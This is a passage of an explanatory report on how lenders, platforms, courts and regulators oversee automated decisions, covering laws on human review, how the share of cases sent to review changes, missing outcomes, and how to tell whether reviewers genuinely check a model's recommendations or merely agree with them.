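Exceptions apply if an automated decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must let applicants request human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. An auto-decline lane can therefore be lawful if refused applicants can get a proper human review afterwards.

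According to guidance from EU data protection authorities, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely passes on the software's answer does not meet this standard.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to credit scores in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low.

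Under the ruling, having a person review the score before a refusal is not always enough. An underwriter must be able to approve someone with a poor score when the rest of the file supports it. The court did not set a limit on how often underwriters may agree with the score, and frequent agreement could simply mean that the score is accurate.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make an auto-decline lane easier to justify, but refused applicants would keep their right to human intervention. The European Parliament and member states had to approve the change and could amend it, so a lender should check the wording in force before relying on the change.

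The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive goes further than Article 22 by giving borrowers a right to an explanation and a review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a person made the final decision. National laws under the directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026.

#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the developers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible. High-risk uses include credit scoring, recruitment, and decisions about public benefits and visa applications. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system.

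Article 14 does not require a person to decide every case. A lender could comply by having trained staff monitor its automatic lanes, but it would still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, add that a company may struggle to oversee a system built on another firm's model because that firm may not provide enough technical information.

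These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for most of the uses above. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, so organisations also need to check the current start date.

#### The UK

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation judging whether human involvement in a decision was "meaningful" must consider, among other things, how much the decision relied on profiling, which includes most credit scoring. The Act does not list what a reviewer must do for involvement to be meaningful, but it lets ministers define the term more closely in regulations.

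The UK data regulator used a similar test in its guidance on the previous law. It expected reviewers to weigh the recommendation, to have the authority and competence to reject it, and to consider other relevant factors. Time pressure could make this difficult. For example, to meet the Home Office's daily target for green-rated visa applications, officers in Croydon had about six minutes for each one in an eight-hour day.

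The Act has made automated refusals easier in most cases, because an organisation no longer needs one of the GDPR's three exceptions. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

#### Health insurance in US states

US lenders can generally refuse credit automatically if they give the applicant the main reasons. Several states' rules for health insurers are stricter and come close to requiring a system that automates only approvals.

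California's law, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional who is competent in the clinical issue can make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers the harm caused by delay, which the Canadian department's policy does not.

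Texas prohibits insurers from using an automated system to make any part of a decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to personally review each such denial and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. A doctor who signs a batch of refusals without opening the files would not meet that standard.

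These state laws have a large gap because federal law generally prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves. Those plans cover most Americans who get insurance through work. An approve-only rule can therefore protect one patient but not another, even if they have the same illness and the same insurance company handles both claims.

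## Why does the share of cases sent to review change over time?

A lender's review share can rise or fall for four reasons, which a single published percentage does not separate. The mix of applicants may change. The lender may change its model, so that the same application gets a different score. It may move its cut-offs. Or it may have too few reviewers for the cases that fall between the cut-offs.

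### Splitting a change into its causes

Let w be a group's share of all applicants and r the fraction of that group's cases that go to review. The overall review share is the sum of w × r over all groups. Between an old period and a new one:

change in review share = sum of (new w − old w) × old r + sum of new w × (new r − old r)

The first sum is the part due to the mix of cases, and the second is the part due to routing.

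With its wide lane, the invented lender reviews 28.1% of group A's cases and 54% of group B's. Suppose group B grows from 20% to 40% of applicants and the spread of scores within each group stays the same. The review share rises from 33.3% to 38.5%, although the lender has not changed its policy. If the lender then adopts the narrower cut-offs, it reviews 7.5% of group A's cases and 16.5% of group B's, and the overall share falls to 11.1%.

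The share of cases sent to review fell from 33.3% to 11.1%, a drop of 22.2 percentage points. Under the formula, the new mix raised the share by 5.2 points and the change in routing lowered it by 27.4, so the lender cut review by more than the overall drop. Whole-system error rose from 4.6% to 4.9% because of the new mix, then to 6.5% because of the new cut-offs.

The split between mix and routing depends on which change comes first in the calculation. If the lender's narrower cut-offs come before the growth of group B, routing accounts for a fall of 24 points and the mix for a rise of only 1.8. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a version of this calculation that in effect averages the two orders. It gives a rise of 3.5 points from the mix and a fall of 25.7 from routing.

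A lender can separate all four causes by rerunning its applications and changing one thing at a time. It must have kept the old model and the data each applicant supplied. In this example, the lender also buys rent and utility records, which make its scores as informative about group B as about group A. Its reviewers then have time for only 600 of the 750 cases in the review lane, and the software decides the rest.

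| What changes | Review share | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 33.3% | – |
| New applicants | 38.5% | +5.2 |
| Narrower cut-offs | 11.1% | −27.4 |
| Better model | 7.5% | −3.6 |
| Too few reviewers | 6.0% | −1.5 |

Here too, the better model's effect depends on the order of the changes. With the wide cut-offs still in place, it would have reduced the review share by about 10 points instead of 3.6.

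Replaying applications also separates changes in routing from changes in who applies within each group, which the simpler formula can't do. If the newest applicants in group B have thinner credit files than earlier ones, more of them will get middling scores and group B's review share will rise. The simpler formula, calculated by group, would wrongly count this rise as an effect of the routing.

### When scores move and cut-offs stay put

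Changes in a model's scores can change the size of the review lane even if the cut-offs stay the same. Upstart, a US company whose software assesses loan applicants for banks and credit unions, estimated in its 2020 share prospectus that a borrower's probability of default can vary by up to a factor of two depending on the economy. Suppose a recession doubles the odds of default for every applicant at the invented lender, and the model correctly reflects this. Scores of 10%, 30% and 60% become 18%, 46% and 75%.

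With the wide cut-offs of 6% and 85%, nobody changes lane. With the narrow cut-offs of 12% and 70%, the 2,400 people in the old 10% band move into review, while the 300 in the old 60% band move out and are refused automatically. The review share rises from 9.3% to 30.3%. Real scores are less bunched, so the change would usually be more gradual, but a lender that plans its staffing from last year's review share could have only about a third of the reviewers it needs.

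Models may also overreact. In the third quarter of 2025, Upstart's model responded to economic warning signs by approving fewer people and raising interest rates (*UPST Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). The share of rate inquiries that led to a loan fell from 23.9% to 20.6%, although applications rose by more than 30%. (Upstart later defined this measure slightly differently and put the earlier figure at 21.0%, so the size of the fall is uncertain.) Dave Girouard, then the chief executive, thought the model might have overreacted. Paul Gu, then the chief technology officer, expected that changes to its calibration would halve the unwanted monthly swings.

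### When there are too few reviewers

Suppose the 10,000 applications arrive in one month and the lender has enough staff for 3,330 reviews. When group B grows to 40% of applicants, the wide lane receives about 3,850 cases a month. If the lender keeps its cut-offs, the queue grows by about 520 cases a month, and after six months the backlog is nearly a month's work. The lender is then sending 38.5% of cases to review, but its reviewers are still deciding only about 33%.

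The lender could instead approve 520 people a month from the 10% band without review. That would add about 31 mistakes a month, because automatic approval is wrong for 10% of the band and reviewers are wrong for 4%. If a review costs $60, approving these people automatically would also cost the lender about $21,000 a month more than hiring enough reviewers.

### Missing outcomes

A lender sees repayment records only for the applicants it approves, so it can't tell which of its refusals were mistakes. Researchers call this problem missing outcomes, or selective labels.

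Whether a smaller review lane makes this worse depends on whether the cases taken out of it are approved or refused. If the invented lender moves the 10% band from review to automatic approval, it gains repayment records because it now lends to everyone in the band, but it loses the reviewers' findings, such as an employer that has shut down. If it closes the lane and automatically refuses the 30% and 60% bands, it gets no repayment records from anyone with a score above 10%.

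The score can then go out of date without the lender noticing. This can happen in the 90% band even with the wide lane. If the true default rate in that band fell to 70%, the system would wrongly refuse 156 people instead of 52, but the lender's loan records would look the same.

In content moderation, the reviewer's judgement is often the only available check on the software. When posts move from review to automatic approval or refusal, the only corrections left for those posts come from appeals and users' complaints.

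#### How good reviewers can make themselves look unnecessary

A lender can also misjudge risk from the review lane's records, because reviewers approve the applicants who look safest to them. Of the 630 people in the 30% band, 441 would repay and 189 would default. If reviewers are wrong about 20% of each group, they approve 353 people who repay and 38 who default, so fewer than 10% of the borrowers they approve in this band default.

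A lender that retrained its model on these loans alone might conclude that a score of 30% was three times too high. The new model would score similar applicants at about 10%, and with the narrow cut-offs the system would approve all 630 automatically. The lender would expect about 61 defaults but get 189. When reviewers are better at spotting bad loans, the loans they approve default less often, which makes the reviewers look less necessary.

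Missing outcomes also affect the two groups unequally. With no review lane, the lender refuses 11.5% of group B's creditworthy applicants and 5.8% of group A's, so it would have more trouble discovering that it had underestimated people in group B. This fits Blattner and Nelson's warning that thin credit files can perpetuate themselves.

#### Borrowing other lenders' records

A lender can fill some of the gap by checking how applicants who didn't borrow from it repaid other lenders. According to the shareholder letter in Upstart's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the company did this in a model it released at the end of 2025, matching past applicants to similar loans they had taken elsewhere. Upstart reports that accuracy improved more than 100 times as much on loans it "didn't previously win" as on the rest.

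That ratio is hard to interpret without the size of either gain, since the gain on Upstart's usual customers may have been tiny. The loans Upstart didn't win also include loans to people who turned down its offer for a competitor's. But a larger gain on the loans it didn't win makes sense, because a model has most to learn about people missing from its training data. The method cannot help with people every lender refused.

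### Approving a few cases at random

The most direct remedy is to approve a small random sample of the people the system would refuse. Suppose the invented lender approves 26 of the 520 people in the 90% band. Each approval costs $900 on average, compared with $40 for a refusal, so the test adds about $22,400 in costs.

Two or three of the 26 will repay if the score is right, and about eight will if the true default rate has fallen to 70%. The lender might decide in advance to investigate if six or more repay. The chance of six or more repaying is 4% if the score is right and 84% if the default rate is 70%. Checking a score that predicts default over 24 months can require up to 24 months of repayments.

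Testing by random approval is much cheaper near a cut-off. With no review lane, approving someone in the 30% band costs only $20 more on average than refusing them, so 50 random approvals would cost about $1,000. A lender could therefore sample heavily near the cut-off and lightly among the riskiest applicants. When it retrains the model, it has to weight each sampled person to represent the people it did not sample, so someone from a 5% sample counts 20 times.

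Borrowers could also be harmed, since about 23 of the 26 people from the 90% band would default and could be left with debts and a worse credit record. Smaller loans would limit the harm, though people may repay a $500 loan more reliably than a $6,000 one. In other settings, random approval would be unacceptable. For example, an immigration department could hardly admit a random sample of people it suspects of being dangerous.

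### Upstart's automated share, 2017 to 2026

Upstart has published one of the longer public series on automated lending. The table combines its prospectus with later results from Upstart (2025) and Upstart (2026). The last column, calculated from the other two, is approximate because the percentages are rounded.

| Period | Loans | Fully automated | Loans involving a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 70,457 | 34% | 46,500 |
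| 2018 | 114,125 | 53% | 53,600 |
| 2019 | 215,122 | 66% | 73,100 |
| January–September 2020 | 176,983 | 69% | 54,900 |
| July–September 2024 | 188,149 | 91% | 16,900 |
| April–June 2025 | 372,599 | 92% | 29,800 |
| July–September 2025 | 428,056 | 91% | 38,500 |
| April–June 2026 | 558,014 | 91% | at most about 50,000 |

The automated share of Upstart's loans nearly doubled between 2017 and 2019 and has been roughly flat since 2024. Upstart's staff handled about 18,000 loans per quarter in 2019 and 38,500 in the third quarter of 2025, even though the automated share had risen from 66% to 91%. Over the year to that quarter, the share did not change, but the number of loans involving a person more than doubled. A company that could not expand its staff that fast would have had to automate more or let applicants wait.

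#### What the percentage leaves out

Upstart's measure divides automated loans by all loans, so it leaves out people who did not get a loan. In the third quarter of 2025, about 19 of every 100 rate inquiries led to a fully automated loan, about two led to a loan involving a person, and the other 79 led to no loan. Those 79 include people the software refused and people who found a better offer or gave up.

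This explains why the automated share hardly changed when the model began refusing more people in 2025. More refusals mean fewer loans, but they don't necessarily change the share of the remaining loans that involve a human reviewer.

The share of loans that are fully automated can rise even when reviewers become stricter. With the wide lane, the invented lender decides 66.7% of applications automatically. If its reviewers approved exactly the 2,721 people in the lane who would repay, 69% of its loans would be fully automated. If they approved only 1,500, the share would be 80%, even though the same number of people went to review.

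Upstart's definition of an automated loan also covers the whole process up to an end point, not only the credit decision, so a loan may not count as automated because someone had to check a document. Subtracting the automated share from one therefore doesn't give the review share as defined for the invented lender, even among successful applicants.

#### Changes in products and definitions

The total is stable, but the figures for particular products have changed a lot. PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves* (2025) reports that Upstart automatically approved less than 1% of its home loans in June 2025, 10% in September and 20% in October. The increase followed the launch of instant property valuations and wider use of automated checks on properties and existing claims against them. Better data can therefore reduce the work left for human reviewers even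 if the lender's tolerance for risk stays the same.

Newer products can also lower the overall automated share. In the last quarter of 2023, 80% of Upstart's small-dollar loans were fully automated, according to Upstart's *2023 Annual Report* (2024). By the third quarter of 2025, small-dollar, car and home loans together brought in 22% of its new borrowers. If those products are still less automated than ordinary personal loans, their growth could keep the overall share at 91% even as the automated share of every product rises. Testing this would require the decomposition above, with products in place of groups, and each product's quarterly automated share.

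The definition of an automated loan has changed as well. In 2020, a loan counted only if nobody was involved between the first rate request and the final payout. By late 2025, a car loan counted if nobody was involved up to the signing of the agreement, and in the 2026 results, car and home loans counted if nobody was involved up to approval. Upstart says it chose the 2026 end point because local requirements and outside parties make human action necessary before the payout. The 2026 figure also leaves out Cash Line, a revolving line of credit, so the last row of the table gives only an upper limit. These changes are too small to explain the rise from 34% to 91%, but they could hide a change of one or two percentage points.

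### Automated moderation under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to report on their automated content moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by language and report every six months. Platforms must also submit their reasons for each restriction to a public database and label the decision as fully, partly or not automated.

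The database covers only posts that a platform removed or restricted, so it omits harmful posts that the software examined and left alone. Upstart's series includes only favourable decisions and this database includes only unfavourable ones, so neither gives the share of cases sent to review.

A change in the mix of posts can change these figures a lot. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 600 of them automatically, and later restores 30 of the 600 after appeals. Then a spam attack adds 1,000 automatic removals, and none of the spammers appeals. The automated share rises from 60% to 80%, and the reversal rate for automatic removals falls from 5% to 1.9%. The platform has treated every other post exactly as before, but the new figures make the platform look more automated and more accurate.

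Comparisons across 2024, 2025 and 2026 need care because the European Commission introduced a standard template partway through. A jump between an old report and a new one may only reflect a change in how platforms count. Platforms had to start collecting data in the new format in July 2025, for reports due from early 2026. Before that, one platform could measure errors by counting successful appeals, while another used a sample checked by its own staff.

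### Planned reductions and forced ones

An organisation can also set out in advance how it will reduce review. Suppose a clinic lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, with checks that decrease in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after prescriptions are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

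The share of prescriptions reviewed before they go out drops from 100% to zero after the hundredth patient. Later prescriptions are reviewed only after they go out, so a review can correct a mistake but may come too late to prevent it. That is easier to accept for an acne cream than for a drug with dangerous side effects.

If the AI made a serious mistake with 1% of patients, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in the first 100, but less than a 1% chance of seeing none in 500. The second stage therefore provides much stronger evidence. Both calculations assume that the physician recognises every mistake. Unless bad results can delay the next stage or bring back the earlier one, the patient count only determines when each stage starts.

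The invented lender could plan a reduction in a similar way. Before automating the whole 10% band, it could approve a random 400 of the 2,400 people without review. If about 40 defaulted, it could be fairly confident that the band's true default rate was between 7% and 13%. At $60 per review, automatic approval is worthwhile only below a 6% risk, so the lender should keep reviewing. At $120, the limit is 12%, which is within that range, so the lender would probably want a larger sample before deciding. It could not estimate the band's default rate from only the loans that reviewers had approved, because the riskiest people would be missing.

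Cutting review to save money can be reasonable if the organisation has counted the harm that extra errors do to applicants. Canada's immigration department wanted to save officers' time, but it tested at least one of its tools on past decisions before using it.

A backlog is a worse guide, because the length of a queue doesn't show whether the software can handle the cases in it. A queue may grow because more applicants have files that are hard to classify automatically. In the example where group B grows to 40% of applicants, a lender that cleared its queue by adopting the narrow cut-offs would make about 164 more mistakes per 10,000 applications, 90 of them in group B. YouTube had little time to test its larger automatic lane when the pandemic sent its reviewers home in 2020, and it had to learn about many of its wrongful removals from appeals. A lender that clears a backlog by refusing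 people automatically would not even have repayment records to show which refusals were mistakes.

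## What does a reviewer's agreement with the model show?

Reviewers may agree with a model because its recommendations are right, because they accept them without checking, or because they make the same mistakes as the model. The agreement rate can be the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, a lender needs to know which recommendations were wrong and what its reviewers did about them. Otherwise, it could close a review lane because its reviewers rarely change recommendations, without realizing that the reviewers aren't checking them.

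### Agreement, overrides and kappa

The agreement rate is the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer's decision matches the model's recommendation. The override rate is the remaining share. Suppose a model recommends approving 800 of 1,000 applications and declining 200, and a reviewer reverses 40 recommendations of each kind.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer declines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
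| Model recommends approval | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Model recommends declining | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The reviewer agrees with the model in 92% of cases, but overrides 5% of the recommended approvals and 20% of the recommended declines. A lender should report the two override rates separately, since overriding an approval denies the applicant a loan, while overriding a decline grants one.

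Some agreement happens by coincidence. A reviewer who approved all 1,000 applications without opening a file would agree with this model 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the model and the reviewer would agree if their decisions were unrelated. Here each approves 80% of cases, so by chance they would both approve 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both decline 4% (0.2 × 0.2), which makes 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.75. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, which is the result for the reviewer who approves everyone.

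Kappa's weakness is that it depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the model now recommends 980 approvals and 20 declines, and the reviewer still overrides 5% of the approvals and 20% of the declines. Agreement rises to 94.7%, but kappa falls to 0.36. A lender that moved its cut-offs might wrongly blame its reviewers for a drop in kappa caused by the new mix of cases.

Kappa is also no defence against rubber-stamping. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation gets a perfect score of 1.

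### Two reviewers who agree equally often

Suppose the model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Two reviewers, Ana and Tom, each review all 1,000 cases and override 80 of the model's recommendations. Because there are only two possible answers, every override either corrects a mistake or creates one.

| | Ana | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 92% | 92% |
| Model's mistakes corrected | 70 | 10 |
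| New mistakes added | 10 | 70 |
| Correct-override rate | 70% | 10% |
| Wrong-override rate | 1.1% | 7.8% |
| Mistakes left after review | 40 | 160 |

The correct-override rate is the share of the model's wrong recommendations that the reviewer reverses (70 of 100 for Ana). The wrong-override rate is the share of the model's right recommendations that the reviewer reverses (10 of 900 for Ana). A lender needs both rates, because a reviewer who reversed every recommendation would have a correct-override rate of 100%.

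Tom is worse than no reviewer, since accepting every recommendation would leave 100 mistakes. He is only slightly better than overriding 80 cases at random, which would correct about eight mistakes and add 72, leaving 164. Yet Ana and Tom have the same agreement rate, and if each reversed 40 recommendations in each direction, they would also have the same kappa.

If the lender knows how often the model is wrong, the agreement rate limits how many mistakes can remain after review. With 100 wrong recommendations and 80 overrides, between 20 and 180 mistakes must remain. With only 10 overrides, the range is 90 to 110. A reviewer who agrees with the model 99% of the time can have corrected at most a tenth of its errors if it is wrong 10% of the time, but could have corrected all of them if it is wrong 1% of the time.

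If all mistakes count equally, an override is worth making when it is more likely to be right than wrong. But a false approval costs the invented lender $1,000 and a false decline $400, so turning an approval into a refusal saves money if more than 28.6% of such overrides are right. Turning a refusal into an approval saves money only if more than 71.4% are right. A cautious underwriter who is usually wrong when refusing people the model would approve might still save the lender money, though those applicants would not benefit.

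### Separating skill from strictness

Two reviewers can be equally good at spotting bad applications and still make very different decisions if one demands more evidence than the other before refusing. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1950s, separates a reviewer's skill from the amount of evidence they demand. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto et al., 2021) explains how a team at Facebook applied it to the people who label posts as breaking or not breaking the platform's rules.

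The theory assumes that a reviewer builds up an overall impression of how bad each case looks and refuses if the impression passes some threshold. Impressions of good cases follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Impressions of bad cases follow the same curve shifted upwards by a distance called d′ ("dee-prime"). A skilled reviewer has a large d′, so the curves overlap little. The threshold, t, measures strictness, and a lower one means more refusals. Both can be worked out from two error rates:

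t = Φ⁻¹(1 − false-positive rate)

d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(false-negative rate)

Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(90%) is 1.28 because 90% of the curve lies below 1.28.

The table applies this to three invented reviewers who each decide 1,000 applications, 200 of them from people who would default.

| Reviewer | Creditworthy applicants declined | Defaulters approved | d′ | Wrong decisions | Declines if risk is above |
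|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10% | 40% | 1.53 | 160 | 35% |
| Strict | 40% | 10% | 1.53 | 340 | 10% |
| Unskilled | 40% | 40% | 0.51 | 400 | 20% |

The strict reviewer makes more than twice as many mistakes as the lenient one but is just as good at telling the applicants apart. The remedy is to change the strict reviewer's standard, which is easier than teaching someone to read a credit file. A new standard would not fix the unskilled reviewer's problem, which is difficulty telling the applicants apart.

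The last column comes from one more step. If φ is the share of applicants who would default, then a reviewer with a given t and d′ is acting as if a false approval were c times as costly as a false decline, where:

c = (1 − φ)/φ × exp(d′²/2 − t × d′)

The reviewer declines anyone whose risk seems higher than 1/(1 + c). The lenient reviewer's c is 1.8 and the strict reviewer's is 8.8. The lender's own costs give a c of 2.5, a cut-off of 28.6%, so the lenient reviewer is slightly too lenient for this lender and the strict one is far too strict.

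The same arithmetic works on overrides, with a wrong recommendation as the thing to detect. Ana's d′ is then 2.8 and Tom's is 0.1.

Bakalar and colleagues at Facebook wanted to know whether labellers held posts from different groups to the same standard. They preferred this method to comparing error rates because easy cases distort error rates. Any labeller will pass a post that reads "Happy birthday!", so a group that posts many birthday greetings will have a low false-positive rate even if labellers are harsh on its borderline posts.

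The method needs a right answer for each case. Facebook took these answers from experts in the written policy, who can also be wrong. The bell curves are also an assumption, and Bakalar and colleagues note that they fit badly if cases fall into three clumps, such as obviously fine, obviously bad and ambiguous. A low d′ is hard to interpret because it may reflect a careless reviewer or a hard set of cases. The same reviewers at the invented lender would look far less skilled in the 30% and 60% bands than in the 10% band.

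### Do reviewers step in where the advice is worst?

An online experiment in Switzerland suggests that they may not. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked people, mostly students, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a maths test from nine facts about each one. In the main group, 184 participants received a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person and could change it freely. A comparison group of 108 had to submit the recommendation unchanged.

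Participants who could change the recommendations changed 63% of them, so they were not simply approving whatever they saw. But they changed the least accurate quarter slightly less often than the rest (60% against 64%), and by a smaller amount when they did (9.6 percentile points against 11.3). Their final predictions were off by 18.0 points on average, compared with 17.4 in the group that could not make changes.

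The loss of accuracy is small, and the study's design made the worst errors hard to catch. Participants saw the same facts the model used, so nothing on the screen revealed when a student had done much better than those facts suggested. A loan underwriter who can phone an employer has a better chance of catching such errors, but one who only rereads the file the model scored does not. Participants also got no feedback, which is common in lending, where a default may take two years to appear.

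Experienced staff with their own information seem to do better. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, describe a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of a child welfare hotline where staff saw some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

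### Judges who override equally often

The bail courts of a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States provide a real example like that of Ana and Tom. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020, which the court had assigned more or less at random to 62 judges. An algorithm recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release, or 18% overall.

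The law told these judges to consider only whether a defendant would miss a court date or commit a new offence, which makes their accuracy unusually easy to define. It is still hard to measure, because nobody sees what detained defendants would have done. To estimate this, the researchers took defendants below a given risk score and compared judges who released different shares of them. They used the pattern to estimate how many would have missed court or committed a new offence if a judge had released them all. Repeating this at many scores gave the algorithm's results at every release rate. The researchers could then compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so differences in leniency did not affect the comparison.

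About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the misconduct rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. The other 10% did better.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar levels of risk and for defendants with similar records, so a court that monitored only agreement could not have identified the better ones. The difference in performance was stable, though, with a correlation of 0.64 between a judge's performance in the first half of the cases and in the second.

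The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges put too much weight on weak signals, such as an address in another state. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug problems and money, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race.

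Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. It relies on comparing the 15.9% misconduct rate among the defendants judges released with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released, and that estimate is uncertain by about a percentage point in either direction. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more robust, since it held when the researchers used other estimation methods and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its harm.

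### How seeing the score raises agreement

Reviewers are more likely to agree with a model's recommendation if they see it before deciding. This can be partly due to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. But the recommendation may also contain useful information.

Suppose Ana first reviews her 1,000 cases without seeing the model's recommendations. She decides 75 of the model's 100 wrong cases correctly and makes 60 mistakes on the 900 that the model gets right. She agrees with the model 86.5% of the time and makes 85 mistakes in total. When she can see the recommendations, her agreement rises to 92%. She now corrects only 70 of the model's mistakes, and automation bias may explain the five extra mistakes she makes on those cases. But she also makes 50 fewer mistakes on the cases that the model gets right, so her total falls to 40. To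 detect automation bias, a lender has to compare how reviewers do with and without the recommendation on the cases that the model gets wrong.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that made this kind of comparison in Dane County, Wisconsin. For each of 1,891 arrests, the trial randomized whether the judge saw a risk tool's recommendation of either cash bail or release without a deposit. The table uses the counts in the 2024 preprint, from which kappa can also be calculated.

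| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Agreement rate | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Kappa | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Recommendations of bail overridden | 57% | 48% |
| Recommendations of release overridden | 15% | 11% |

Judges who had not seen the recommendation agreed with it 70% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give this figure for judges who received the assessment. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 points, so most of the agreement did not come from following advice.

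The extra agreement did not make the decisions detectably more accurate. The trial could measure the difference in error rates between the two sets of cases, but not either rate itself, because nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved without it. Random assignment gave both sets about the same share of people who would have behaved well. If judges released fewer of those people in one set, they must have imposed unnecessary bail on more of them.

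Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool on its own would have done worse than the judges, mainly by recommending unnecessary bail. This study and the one in the mid-Atlantic city measure different things, so their apparently opposite results do not necessarily conflict. The Wisconsin tool recommended bail in 36% of cases and judges set it in 25%, so the comparison reflects how strict the tool was as well as how well it predicted. With a higher cut-off, the tool might have done as well as the judges.

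#### Recommendations, scores and buttons

Seeing a recommendation can matter more in close cases. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone against advice may be blamed if it goes wrong, while one who followed the advice can point to it. The Home Office's visa centre in Croydon gave staff a similar reason to follow its software by making managers check only the decisions that went against the software's rating.

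Outside pressure can have the same effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain, and went back to normal afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the judges' agreement with the recommendations was a poor measure of the quality of their decisions.

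College admissions officers, by contrast, seem to have paid little attention to the exact score. At a selective American university, Lee and colleagues trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different past data. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, they randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. Getting the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores were far apart.

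This is good evidence that the officers were not just following the score. It doesn't show that their decisions were right, and Lee and colleagues designed the study for a field with no agreed right answer. It also doesn't show that officers ignored the scores altogether, since every application came with one. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university attached no recommended decision to the score. A loan file labelled "recommended decline" is closer to what the bail judges saw, so a lender should not assume that its underwriters are as independent as these officers.

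The design of the screen may also matter. RisCanvi predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Its users see the system's assessment first and then press one button to confirm it or another to change it, so they never record an independent judgement. They agree with the system 96.8% of the time, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, which suggests that the assessment acts as an anchor. The paper contrasts this with the system's positive predictive value, the share of flagged prisoners who go on to reoffend, which is only 18%.

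Those two numbers do not prove that staff accept the system's mistakes, though together they look bad. An 18% risk may be several times the average and a good reason for caution. Most of the agreement could also be about prisoners whom both the system and the staff rate as low-risk. The correct-override rate would settle the question, as would a sample of cases in which staff wrote down their own assessment before seeing the system's.

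Frequent overrides are weak evidence that reviewers don't rely too much on a model. Tom overrides the model as often as Ana does, but he still accepts 90 of its 100 wrong recommendations. This weakens the case for Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that research on courts gives no sign of over-reliance on algorithms, which they base partly on how often judges override them.

### Scoring a model against its own reviewers

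When true outcomes are missing, an organisation may treat its reviewers' decisions as correct and count every disagreement as a mistake by the model. The resulting error rate only measures how often reviewers override the model.

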